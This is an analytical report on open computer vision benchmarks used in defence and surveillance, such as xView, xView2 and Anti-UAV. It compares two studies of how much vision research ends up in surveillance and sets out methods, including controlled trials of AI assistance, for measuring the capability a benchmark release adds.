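| xView2 (2019) | The Defense Innovation Unit, as DIUx was by then known | Find buildings and grade the damage to them | Weighted F1 |
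| Anti-UAV (from 2020) | Researchers at Chinese universities and institutes | Follow a drone in thermal video | State accuracy |

The overlap score divides the area that the predicted and true outlines share by the total area that they cover. If each outline covers 100 square metres and they share 80, the score is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. F1 combines precision, the share of the software's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the real objects that it finds:

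F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Dstl's contest attracted people with no connection to defence. The third-placed team, out of 419 entries, included an employee of the debt-collection company True Accord. *Satellite Imagery Feature Detection using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Iglovikov, Mushinskiy and Osin, 2017) describes the team's method as simpler than the top two and easy to scale up for automatic mapping. It is not publicly known whether Dstl ever scaled it up, but the laboratory could at least compare hundreds of approaches from people it would probably not have hired.

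The defence contractor Lockheed Martin competed in Functional Map of the World. For this contest, IARPA released about a million satellite images, which cover 207 countries according to *There is no data like more data* (2021), and asked entrants to sort them into 62 types of site, including shipyards, airstrips and tunnel openings. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (Pritt and Chern, 2020) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which was in second place among 50 competitors while the contest was still running. It classified 83% of the images correctly, including 99% of wind farms but only 37% of police stations. The company started from networks that others had trained on ImageNet, another public benchmark, and this cut the training time from weeks to days.

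The next benchmark, xView, covered vehicles and ships as well as buildings. *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) lists census mapping, economic reporting and disaster response as possible uses. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) states more directly that the organisers wanted new solutions for "both national security and disaster response". The 60 classes include cargo planes, oil tankers and eight kinds of truck, but no tanks or missile launchers. A military user would have to add those classes using its own images, but could reuse much of the method.

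The early results were too poor for most purposes. The organisers' best baseline averaged 26% across the 60 classes, with 67% for passenger and cargo planes and under 1% for pickup trucks. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (Pritt, 2020) reports that the contest's winners did not exceed 30%. Pritt, also at Lockheed Martin, then used xView to build what he called automated target recognition software. He taught the network what was not a target by reusing a technique from the company's Functional Map of the World entry. The software found 76 of the 79 planes in his test and raised seven false alarms. This result is not directly comparable with the winners' 30%, because he chose one of the easiest classes and they had to handle all 60.

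In Pritt's paper, "target" means any object the software looks for, and he lists traffic planning, disaster response and maritime law enforcement as applications. The paper shows that a weapons manufacturer learned from both contests and developed its methods further. It does not show that the software entered service, and there appears to be no record of any Functional Map of the World or xView entry being used operationally. American defence and intelligence agencies paid for both datasets, so it would not be surprising if they had used the results. It would be less expected for other countries' armed forces to benefit, but they could download the same labelled images for free.

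### xView2 after earthquakes and fires

Humanitarian responders have used entries to the xView2 contest in the field. The organisers supplied satellite images of about 850,000 buildings, taken before and after disasters, with each building graded as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed. Finding the buildings counted for 30% of the score and grading the damage for 70%. The Defense Innovation Unit then published code from the winning entries.

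MIT Technology Review reported in February 2023 that at least two United Nations search and rescue teams had used xView2 in Adıyaman after the earthquakes in Turkey, and that it had helped them find damaged areas they had not known about. Responders had also used it after wildfires in California and Australia. The software needs a clear view from above, and it can miss damage when a building has lost its walls but its roof still looks intact. But a map of probable damage helps a rescue team decide where to go first.

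The documented uses of xView2 are in disaster response, which is good evidence that a defence body's open contest can serve a civilian purpose. The same comparison of before-and-after images could plausibly help an air force check what a strike had destroyed.

### Tracking drones

The Anti-UAV challenges are harder to classify. Their organisers come from institutions such as the Institute of North Electronic Equipment and Beijing Institute of Technology. *The 3rd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge* (2023) states their purpose as defence against drone accidents. Spotting drones is useful both to airports and to armies under drone attack. Unlike the other contests, these challenges do not involve watching people, and their most likely military use is defensive.

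The first Anti-UAV contest, in 2020, included 160 video sequences. *The 2nd Anti-UAV Workshop & Challenge* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 24 teams entered the second contest, which used 280 thermal videos. In the third contest, one task gave the software the drone's position in the first frame, while the other required it to find the drone itself.

State accuracy is the average score across all frames. When the drone is visible, the score is the overlap between the software's box and the correct one. When the drone is out of sight, the score is 1 if the software reports nothing and 0 otherwise. If the overlap is 0.6 in each of 80 frames and the software correctly reports nothing in the other 20, its state accuracy is (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 1) ÷ 100, or 68%.

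*CST Anti-UAV* (2025) tested 20 methods on a new dataset of tiny drones against cluttered backgrounds. The best one scored 35.9%, compared with 67.7% on Anti-UAV410, an older benchmark in the same family. A system chosen for its older score could therefore lose track of a small drone over a busy city.

There also appears to be no record of an Anti-UAV entry being used operationally, though researchers have continued to build on the data. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that reuses the public Anti-UAV videos to test the tracking of several drones at once, partly because the original contests offered only limited access to scoring. The paper also covers how much computing power a tracker needs, which matters for running one on a small device next to the camera.

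## How much computer vision research ends up in surveillance?

Individual cases such as NtechLab, GeoSpy and NVIDIA's re-identification model can't show how often computer vision research ends up in surveillance. Two studies have tried to measure this across the field, with very different results. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) found that 79% of patent-cited papers from the 2010s were cited by at least one surveillance patent. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) estimated that 5.5% of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 dealt with a surveillance task. Much of the gap depends on whether general methods such as object detection should count as surveillance research.

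### From papers to patents

Kalluri and colleagues studied the proceedings of the CVPR conference from 1990 to 2020. They report linking more than 19,000 papers to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The links came from a program that extracts citations from the text of patents, which Marx and Fuegi (2022) describe in *Reliance on science by inventors*. In tests, over 99% of the citations the program found were correct, but it missed 22% of those it should have found.

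The group also closely read 100 papers from the 2010s, along with a patent citing each one, and recorded the most specific kind of human data in each document. Among the papers, 35% dealt with body parts, usually faces, 36% with whole bodies, 18% with places such as homes, offices and roads, and 1% with other personal traces, such as someone's tastes or social status. Together, these categories cover 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. Bodies and body parts alone account for 68% of the 200 documents. Only one paper and one patent dealt solely with non-human data, and the remaining documents mentioned generic images or objects.

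The 90% figure covers some very mild cases, such as a paper in the "human spaces" category that describes a way to divide a scene into objects and whose example picture happens to show an office. The 68% figure is harder to dismiss, although it includes software that detects pedestrians so that a car can avoid them. Both figures describe only papers that patents cite and may not hold for the conference's other papers.

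The close reading also found that several documents make their work sound benign by defining "objects" to include people and then discussing only objects. One paper on classifying objects never mentions humans in its text, but tiny print in a figure shows that its categories include "person" and "person sitting". A count based on titles or abstracts would miss this paper.

### The fivefold rise

Kalluri and colleagues searched the whole collection of patents for 57 words and phrases. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any of them, and a paper as used in surveillance if at least one such patent cited it. By this measure, the number of papers used in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The table shows where the rise comes from. Its last two rows are the study's totals multiplied by its percentages.

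| | 1990s | 2010s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that patents cite | 664 | 2,327 | 3.5 |
| Share used in surveillance patents | 50% | 79% | 1.6 |
| Papers used in surveillance patents | about 332 | about 1,838 | 5.5 |
| Papers used only in other patents | about 332 | about 489 | 1.5 |

If the share had stayed at 50%, the number of papers used in surveillance patents would still have risen 3.5 times, because patents cited many more papers overall. The data for each decade cover eight years. CVPR did not take place in 1990 or 1995, and the researchers left out 2018 and 2019 because a patent usually follows a paper by three or four years.

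Much of the 3.5-fold increase probably reflects the growth of the field. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) reports that the top vision conferences published about 1,000 papers in 2010 and nearly 2,500 in 2019. The share written jointly by university and company researchers rose from 15% to 37%, which may also have led to more patents. These figures don't go back to the 1990s, so they can't show how much of the increase is due to either trend.

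The rise from 50% to 79% is better evidence of a shift toward surveillance. Paper titles changed in the same direction, from words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" in the 1990s to "semantic", "action" and "person" in the 2010s. Papers from the 1990s had also been available for surveillance patents to cite for about 20 years longer, yet their share was lower. However, mentioning a social network or an online purchase was enough for a patent to count as surveillance, and recent patents are more likely to mention these things whatever the invention is for.

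### How much the keywords catch

The list includes "surveillance", "facial recognition" and "prisoner", but also "hand", "face", "office", "street", "friend", "recommend" and "security". A patent could match "hand" because it contains the phrase "on the other hand", or "face" because it describes the face of a cube. Kalluri and colleagues tested each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that contained it, and dropped unreliable ones such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. Ten patents are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate. A word that was misleading in 26% of patents would still produce no errors in a sample of ten about once in 20 tries (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

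Even with this broad list, the search flagged only about 11,000 of the 23,000 patents (48%). The share of papers is higher because one flagged patent is enough for a paper to count. If each patent had a 48% chance of containing one of the words, independently of the others, a paper cited by one patent would count 48% of the time, a paper cited by two 73% of the time, and a paper cited by three 86% of the time. The 79% therefore depends on how many patents cite each paper as well as on what those patents are for.

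Kalluri and colleagues argue that their counts are, if anything, too low. For some patents they could search only the abstract, the citation data had gaps, and a patent that calls people "objects" may contain none of the search terms. These omissions are real, but the counts also include false matches, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

The same problem affects the study's broadest conclusion, that for 74% of institutions, 83% of countries and 69% of subfields, most of the papers cited by patents appear in surveillance patents. Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, called this "pervasive and normalised surveillance" in a statement from Trinity College Dublin when *Nature* published the study. The result is good evidence that a few laboratories are not solely responsible. But a loose word list would also produce majorities almost everywhere, including in subfields such as computer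 graphics that have no obvious connection to watching people.

### Counting papers by task

Acharya and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) trained a language model to identify the research tasks in a paper's title and abstract, and ran it on English-language papers from six large databases. They then counted papers on six tasks: face recognition, person re-identification, action recognition, emotion recognition, crowd counting, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system.

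About 14,000 of roughly 260,000 computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 were identified as surveillance research, and the share stayed fairly stable over those years. Surveillance was the most common specific application among the 100 most frequent tasks. Face recognition alone appeared in over a thousand papers in 2019.

The six tasks leave out a lot. Acharya and colleagues excluded recognising vehicles across cameras because they were interested in the surveillance of people. They also excluded aligning faces, which is needed for face recognition but also used in photo filters, and removing noise from images, which helps with wedding photos as well as security footage. Adding papers that mention general terms such as "video surveillance" and "public safety" would still have left the total under 7%. However, the 5.5% includes harmless work, since the same face recognition research can help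 tag friends in photos.

Researchers at Chinese institutions produced 36% of the surveillance papers in 2015 and 42% in 2019. This mainly reflects how much computer vision research China produces. About 6% of Chinese computer vision papers dealt with surveillance tasks, compared with 4% in the United States and the European Union and 7–8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. The exception was re-identification, where China produced 56% of the papers. More than half of the American surveillance papers had co-authors abroad, most often in China.

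### Why the two figures are so far apart

| | Kalluri and colleagues | Acharya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers covered | One leading conference, 1990–2020 | English-language papers of all kinds, 2015–2019 |
| What counts as surveillance | Gathering data that can be connected to people | Six tasks for watching people |
| How they detect it | Any of 57 terms in a patent that cites the paper | Task names in the paper's title or abstract |
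| Share is out of | Papers that patents cite | All computer vision papers |
| Result | 79% (2010s) | 5.5% |

Acharya and colleagues would not count a paper that improves object detection in general, because object detection isn't one of their six tasks, but Kalluri and colleagues would count it if a patent for a car's braking system cited the paper and mentioned a pedestrian.

The denominator accounts for part of the gap. CVPR accepted 438 papers in 2011. If it accepted at least that many in each of the other years from 2010 to 2017, it published over 3,500 papers in that period, and the 1,838 used in surveillance patents were at most about 52% of them, leaving aside citations that the program missed. The true share may well be lower, because the conference was growing quickly. It accepted 1,294 papers in 2019, according to the IEEE Computer Society, one of its sponsors. Even those were under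 2% of that year's computer vision papers in the CSET study. Papers at a leading conference probably attract more patent citations than most, so the 52% can't be applied to the whole field.

That still leaves a ninefold difference, and general-purpose methods probably explain most of it. Acharya and colleagues found that common general-purpose tasks appeared in about half of the computer vision papers from 2019. If they had counted all of these papers as surveillance research, their figure would also have been about half, close to the 52% from the patents. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that the two studies differ more in what they classify as surveillance than in what they found researchers doing.

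There is a good argument for counting general methods. Acharya and colleagues point to a widely cited 2019 paper on re-identification, which suggested that general improvements in training neural networks had raised scores on Market-1501, the supermarket dataset, more than methods designed for re-identification had. More recently, general AI models have learned to answer questions about video in ordinary language, which Schneier (2026) singles out as new in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*. He quotes a European official who called the ability to search for behaviour "the holy grail of surveillance". Both studies' data end before this change, and a list of six specialised tasks would capture even less of it.

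But counting every general method makes the word "surveillance" less informative. In 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Luca Soldaini, another of Kalluri's co-authors, defended including self-driving cars. He said the cars collect images of people without their consent, and that police have requested the footage as evidence. This is a fair concern about cars with cameras, but the footage would be just as useful to the police if the car's software were worse at detecting pedestrians, so the research doesn't create the problem in this case.

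The 5.5% figure is the better starting point for estimating how much research sets out to analyse people in ways that would help surveillance, though it probably undercounts papers that include people under "objects". The patent study better shows how widely inventors draw on research that was not about surveillance, but its 79% is not the share of all computer vision research that ends up being used to watch people.

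### What a patent citation shows

A patent's citation of a paper is limited evidence that the invention used the research. American patent applicants are legally required to disclose relevant earlier work and can lose the ability to enforce a patent if they don't, so they have a reason to cite generously. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) examined 15.9 million links between patents and papers and found that, in most cases, the paper was not among the 1,000 closest in content to the patent. Some of those papers may still have mattered, since a general training method can be essential to an invention without resembling it.

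Patent examiners add some of the citations, and *Discoverability matters* (2026) describes a long disagreement over whether these are noise or especially relevant. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) cites interviews with 36 inventors, who rated 44% of the scientific citations in their patents as important or very important and another 34% as background. If computer vision is similar, the citations are some evidence of what inventors learned from, but a single citation may mean very little.

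Citations also miss some of the ways research reaches companies. *Lens or Prism?* compared patents with a survey of company laboratories and found that citations reflect published knowledge but seem to miss what companies learn through private contacts and contracts. For example, if a consultant explains a method to a camera company, the company's patents may not cite the research behind it.

Even when an inventor did rely on a paper, the patent does not show that anyone built or bought the product. One patent in Kalluri and colleagues' sample lists automated patrols of the US border with Canada or Mexico as a possible application. That is good evidence of what the applicant had in mind, but border agencies may never have used the invention. The police emails about GeoSpy are much stronger evidence, though only for one product.

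### Why neither study measures the effect of benchmarks

CVPR papers include new datasets, methods and theoretical work, and the patent study does not report benchmarks separately. When a patent cites a paper that tested its method on a public dataset, the inventor may have needed only the method. A company can also train a product on a benchmark without citing it in a patent. NVIDIA's use of Market-1501, for example, is known from the company's model card. Patent tracing could still help estimate uplift if researchers combined it with evidence of what companies could have built without the benchmark.

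The CSET study is more closely tied to benchmarks, because its model learned task names from Papers With Code, a website that tracked benchmark results. The study found that re-identification papers rose from 150 in 2015, the year Market-1501 came out, to almost 600 in 2019. Market-1501 may well have contributed to this growth, but better neural networks and growing demand from camera operators could have produced much of it, and Acharya and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

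## How could the capability added by an open benchmark be measured?

To measure the capability a benchmark added, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Patents and paper counts can't show what a surveillance company would have managed if nobody had published the benchmark. A research institute has tried to make this kind of estimate for one open programme, a series of contests on text search. Researchers in biology and cybersecurity have also run controlled trials of AI tools, and surveillance researchers could borrow their designs.

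### Two measures of uplift

The word "uplift" is used loosely. In AI evaluation it usually means the change in what people can do once they have access to an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. For a benchmark, uplift can be defined for a given actor a, task k and date t:

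uplift(a, k, t) = C₁(a, k, t) − C₀(a, k, t)

Here C₁ is the actor's capability with the release, and C₀ is the capability the same actor would have had on the same date without it. C₀ includes whatever the actor could have bought, downloaded or developed instead.

The second measure is how much sooner an actor reaches some level of capability because of the release. If the actor reaches that level in month T₁ with the release and would have reached it in month T₀ otherwise, the difference is T₀ − T₁ months.

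In an example with invented numbers, the best software for matching people between cameras finds the right person 70% of the time. A year-long contest raises this to 85%, and then progress stops. Without the contest, private companies would have gained 10 percentage points a year until they too reached 85%.

| Months after the contest opens | With the contest | Without it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
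| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 12 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 18 | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

The organisers could truthfully announce a 15-point improvement, but the uplift after a year is 5 points, because private work would have reached 80% anyway. The contest has brought the 85% rate forward by six months.

The gain also depends on the actor. A company that had already reached 85% with its own data gains nothing. A small vendor that has no footage and would have stayed at 70% gains the full 15 points, if it can use what the contest produced.

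The two measures can give quite different impressions when progress is slow, because a small gain in accuracy can then mean a long head start. If private work had slowed to 2 points a year after reaching 80%, the uplift at month 12 would still be 5 points, but the contest would have brought the 85% rate forward by two and a half years.

### From uplift to risk

More capability doesn't always mean more harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what society already faces. They designed it for AI models whose weights anyone can download, but it also suits datasets. For a dataset of people filmed by several cameras, their six steps might look like this:

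1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. An example is a police force that wants to trace a protester's route through a city.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release. The force may already own tracking software, or have enough officers to watch the video.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as court orders or limits on how long a city keeps footage.
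4. Estimate how much the release adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Uplift is part of the fourth step. The risk it adds depends on whether anything stops the police from using the software, so a large uplift may add less risk where a court reliably stops them than a small one does where nothing stops them.

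Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Most had described a threat without showing that open models made it worse. Kapoor and colleagues themselves found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce and which victims could do little to prevent. Surveillance is probably closer to the second case, since people filmed in a crowd can do little about the software that analyzes the footage.

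The measured gain in capability depends on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be either a more restricted release or no release. The organiser of a face recognition contest could compare publishing the photos with keeping them on a private server and publishing only the scores. Companies also learn from scores, so the difference between those two options may be smaller than the difference between holding the contest and not holding it.

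Their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison made at release does not establish how much harm may follow, and that most evaluations still lack systematic baselines.

### Comparing scores before and after

The easiest method is to plot scores over time and see whether progress speeds up after the release. This requires a consistent test, but contest organisers often make the task harder each year, so scores may fall even as systems improve. There may also be no comparable scores from before the first contest.

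One way to measure the added capability is to keep old software and run it all on the same test. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of open contests on searching documents that NIST began in 1992. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how three researchers tested each year's improvements on the original 1992 documents and questions. Most systems had improved significantly by 1997. The researchers' own system had improved by 20–25% a year on the main task.

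These figures show progress on the same test, but not how much of it TREC caused. Computers also became faster over those five years, and search companies had their own reasons to invest. The main error in this method is crediting the benchmark with everything that happened after it. A researcher who extends the earlier trend to estimate C₀ must assume that nothing else changed, which is hard to defend in a field where a new kind of neural network can raise scores on every task at once.

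Researchers can estimate a benchmark's effect by comparing progress on its task with progress on a similar task that has no benchmark. If accuracy rises by 15 points on the first task and 10 points on the second (again, invented numbers), the estimated effect is 5 points. But organisers tend to start contests on problems that already look solvable, so the first task might have improved faster even without the benchmark.

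### Following papers and patents

The same comparison works for citations. The patent study by Kalluri and colleagues measured how often surveillance patents cite vision papers, but did not estimate how often they would have done so without a given dataset. To estimate that, a researcher could pair tasks that had similar numbers of papers and patents before one of them received a large public dataset in a given year, then compare how often surveillance patents cited papers on each task afterward. Re-identification would be a good candidate because the number of papers on it grew quickly after Market-1501 came out.

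How researchers choose datasets makes such a study harder. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, examined tens of thousands of uses of datasets recorded by Papers With Code. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one:

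G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n² x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. If papers on a task used four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the corrected figure would be 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020. Concentration rose between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task.

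The pattern is just as uneven across all of computer vision. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95%. An average effect per benchmark would therefore mean little, because most releases probably add almost nothing while a few may redirect a whole field.

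Concentration also makes C₀ harder to estimate. If a popular dataset had never appeared, researchers might have converged on another and made similar progress. The uplift from the popular dataset would then be only its advantage over that substitute, however many papers cite it.

Researchers also reuse datasets across tasks. In at least half of the computer vision tasks that Koch and colleagues studied, researchers used datasets borrowed from another task at least 71.9% of the time. A comparison task may therefore have benefited from the benchmark being studied, which would make the estimate of the benchmark's effect too low.

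The records contain errors. Papers With Code sometimes linked a paper to a dataset just because the paper mentioned the dataset's name several times, so Koch and colleagues counted only uses where the paper and the dataset shared a task. That removed many false links but probably also some unexpected uses, which matter most for surveillance. *LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, points out that researchers may cite a dataset paper for its other contributions without using the data. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) relies on an archive of Papers With Code from July 2025, so a study of later benchmarks would need a newer source.

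Patent citations also miss much of a benchmark's use. In a survey by Rowe and colleagues, 91 of 93 American researchers had used TREC's test collections, but only 13 had referred to a TREC paper in a patent filing. Two-thirds of the 93 worked at universities, so the gap may be smaller among company researchers.

### Download records

Download records are the most direct evidence of who wanted a dataset. They are useful only if they include names, dates and the intended use, which anonymous downloads from a public site do not provide. Even good records show only how many copies were downloaded, not how much capability the dataset added, and people can pass on copies without the organiser's knowledge.

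An organiser who knows who requested the data could survey a random sample of them a year later. The most useful question would be what they would have used instead, because the answer bears directly on C₀. Some would not reply, and a company that had broken the licence would have good reason not to, so the survey would provide more information about ordinary users than about those who cause most concern.

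### Training with and without the data

An experiment can separate a dataset's contribution from other developments of the same period. The researcher trains the same model twice, once with the benchmark's data and once without, and tests both versions on a task that resembles surveillance. For person re-identification, the task could be to track consenting volunteers through a building whose cameras supplied none of the training images.

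The version without the benchmark is difficult to construct. If the researcher removes the data without replacing it, the experiment measures the value of having any data at all. For example, the 8 points that Wu and colleagues' small geolocation model gained from ordinary training reflect the value of located photos in general. A developer without that particular collection could have gathered other photos from Flickr or Mapillary, so the collection itself probably added much less.

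OpenStreetView-5M reports a comparison closer to what is needed. It used StreetCLIP and the ordinary CLIP model, which anyone could already download, for the same photo lookup. For that use, StreetCLIP's release added about half a point.

A good experiment would compare three versions of the model, one trained on what the actor already has, one that adds the best substitute the actor could get, and one that adds the new benchmark. The difference in performance between the last two shows how much capability the benchmark adds. The researcher should put equal effort into tuning each version, because neglecting the baseline can easily exaggerate the effect. Repeating the training several times shows how much the results vary by chance.

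The researcher can represent different actors by varying the amount of private data, for example by running the experiment with no private images, then with 10,000, then with a million. The benefit of the public data should shrink as the private collection grows. The MegaFace results are tentative evidence of this, as 3DiVi improved when it switched to the free training photos, while two stronger entrants got worse.

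The score must also suit the use. For a system used to watch crowds, the researcher should compare the versions at the same false alarm rate, as in IARPA's 2017 prize challenge.

This method's main flaw is that it measures only the effect of the data. A contest also attracts researchers, who publish methods that work just as well on private images. All three versions of the model could use these methods, so their effect would cancel out. Because NtechLab has a large private collection of images, it would show almost no uplift in such an experiment, even if it had learned a great deal from other entrants.

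### Trials with operators

A more accurate model may not help the person using it. For example, an officer may ignore a correct match or trust a wrong one. A trial with operators tests the person and the software together, and AI researchers have recently run several on tasks with serious potential for misuse.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group used only the internet, and the other also used AI chatbots. Participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and those judging the results did not know which group each participant was in. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76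 without.

The trial had too few successes to establish that chatbots provided zero uplift. Its results were compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6 times. People with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range still included no effect. A surveillance trial would have the same problem if it measured only whether an operator found a suspect. Recording how much of the route the operator reconstructed would reveal smaller differences.

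The result also dated quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. At one fully computer-based step, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a correct choice and method in their last attempt, and the mistakes often followed bad advice from the chatbots. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. Trial results should therefore always include the date of the tools tested.

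*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in cybersecurity. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI coding assistant. Everyone had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a computer network. Those with the assistant averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs.

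They also made far more attempts on systems they had no permission to test, 505 compared with 8. The equivalent in surveillance would be following the wrong person, which a trial that counted only successful searches would miss.

Yu and colleagues also ran the assistant with no human operator. It scored 76, above the average for people who had its help, but never got into the internal part of the network, whereas 13 of the 20 assisted people did. Testing the software alone is worth copying because it shows what the operator adds. The trial doesn't measure the uplift from one particular release, because the people without the assistant had no AI model at all, while a real attacker could have chosen another one. The 39-point gap is therefore more like the 15 points in the invented contest than the 5.

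*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased AI model helped 527 non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. One group planned with ordinary internet search and a second with the model. A third began with search and revised its plans with the model on another day. Experts graded the plans without knowing how people had produced them. The researchers decided beforehand that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

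Separating new work from revision makes sense for surveillance too, since police may use software either to start a search or to check one that officers have already done. But no group revised a plan without the model, so some of the third group's improvement may have come from having a second day. A surveillance trial should include a group that gets the extra time but no new tool.

Researchers can test surveillance capability more directly than weapons capability. Participants in the weapons study could only write plans, and experts had to guess whether the plans would work. In a surveillance trial, volunteers can walk through a building while operators try to trace them, and the researcher can check the results against the volunteers' known routes.

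The number of participants needed is a practical obstacle. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a trial of AI assistance for fixing software flaws, needed 60 people to detect a medium-sized effect, even though each person worked both with and without help. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between match rates of 85% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 900 searches in each group. For rates of 85% and 70%, it requires about 120. The honest comparison therefore needs many more searches than the misleading one. It needs even more if each operator does many searches, because one person's results tend to resemble each other.

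Much smaller studies mostly show how people use a tool. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one student with no hacking experience who used an AI system on tasks from a national contest. No similar student worked unaided for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the result was due to the system. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with five participants. All five were co-authors and knew when they had AI help, so they published detailed logs to address the risk of bias.

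Finding the right participants is also hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that a truly representative sample is probably impossible for such studies, and recommends recording participants' backgrounds to learn how different people use the tools. In a trial of surveillance software, students would be easy to recruit, but experienced detectives might gain less from the software than students do, or know better when to distrust it.

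### Asking experts

TREC is also the subject of an unusually direct attempt to estimate an open benchmark's effect. NIST hired the research institute RTI International to compare what had happened to what would have happened if TREC had never existed. Rowe and colleagues asked researchers in the field how much faster people could find information on the web in 2009 than in 1999, and how much of the improvement was due to TREC. On average, the researchers attributed 32% of it to TREC. If that is right, about two-thirds of the progress would have happened without TREC.

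The number may be unreliable. Almost everyone who answered had used TREC's resources, and people may overrate a programme that helped their careers. They also had to guess what would have happened without TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its document collections failed to keep up with those of the search companies. That period covers most of the decade in the question. His account fits the definition of uplift well, since the same contests could help a university group a great deal but barely help a company with a larger collection.

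Experts can also make forecasts before a release. An organiser might ask them when a vendor with no footage of its own will be able to match people between cameras at a given accuracy, first assuming the dataset is released and then assuming it isn't. The gap between the two dates is an estimate of how many months the release would bring the capability forward. Forecasts need little data and can account for future methods that no experiment can yet test.

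Only one of the two forecasts can be checked. If the organiser publishes the data, nobody will learn when the vendor would have succeeded without it. An organiser with several similar datasets could address this by publishing a random selection first and the rest a year later. Progress on the delayed tasks would show roughly what happens without a release, although methods developed on the published data could still be used on them.

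### A test before release

An organiser could combine these methods into a test that takes a few months:

1. Choose two or three actors of concern, such as a small vendor with no footage, an established surveillance company and a police force that buys finished products. For each one, write down the task, the date and the smallest uplift that would change the decision to release.
2. List what each actor can already buy or download, and build the strongest baseline that its budget would allow. Somebody who does not want the benchmark to look harmless should check this step, because a weak baseline exaggerates the uplift and an unrealistically strong one hides it.
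3. Train models with the actor's existing data, with the best substitute added and with the benchmark added. Test them on private footage of volunteers at a fixed rate of false alarms.
4. If the difference is close to the limit or above it, run a trial with operators, including a group that uses the best existing software.
5. Ask forecasters for the dates with and without the release, and have them write down their reasons before they see each other's answers.
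6. Repeat the comparison for a restricted version, such as one with fewer images or with scoring on a private server.
7. Publish the estimates with their ranges, and set a date for repeating the test.

The third step need not be expensive. StreetCLIP took less than a day to train, and the AI City Challenge has already filmed consenting people for a test. The operator trial would cost far more, so it comes later and only for doubtful cases. The organiser should also keep the trained models private, since they would be the most useful thing a surveillance company could obtain.

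Such a test would be weakest for the established company, because the organiser can't see its private data. It would also miss unplanned uses. Nearly half of the American researchers in the TREC survey (44 of 93) had used TREC's collections for tasks that TREC never studied. An organiser can test two or three likely uses, but a dataset may prove valuable for something else, or when combined with a dataset that doesn't exist yet.

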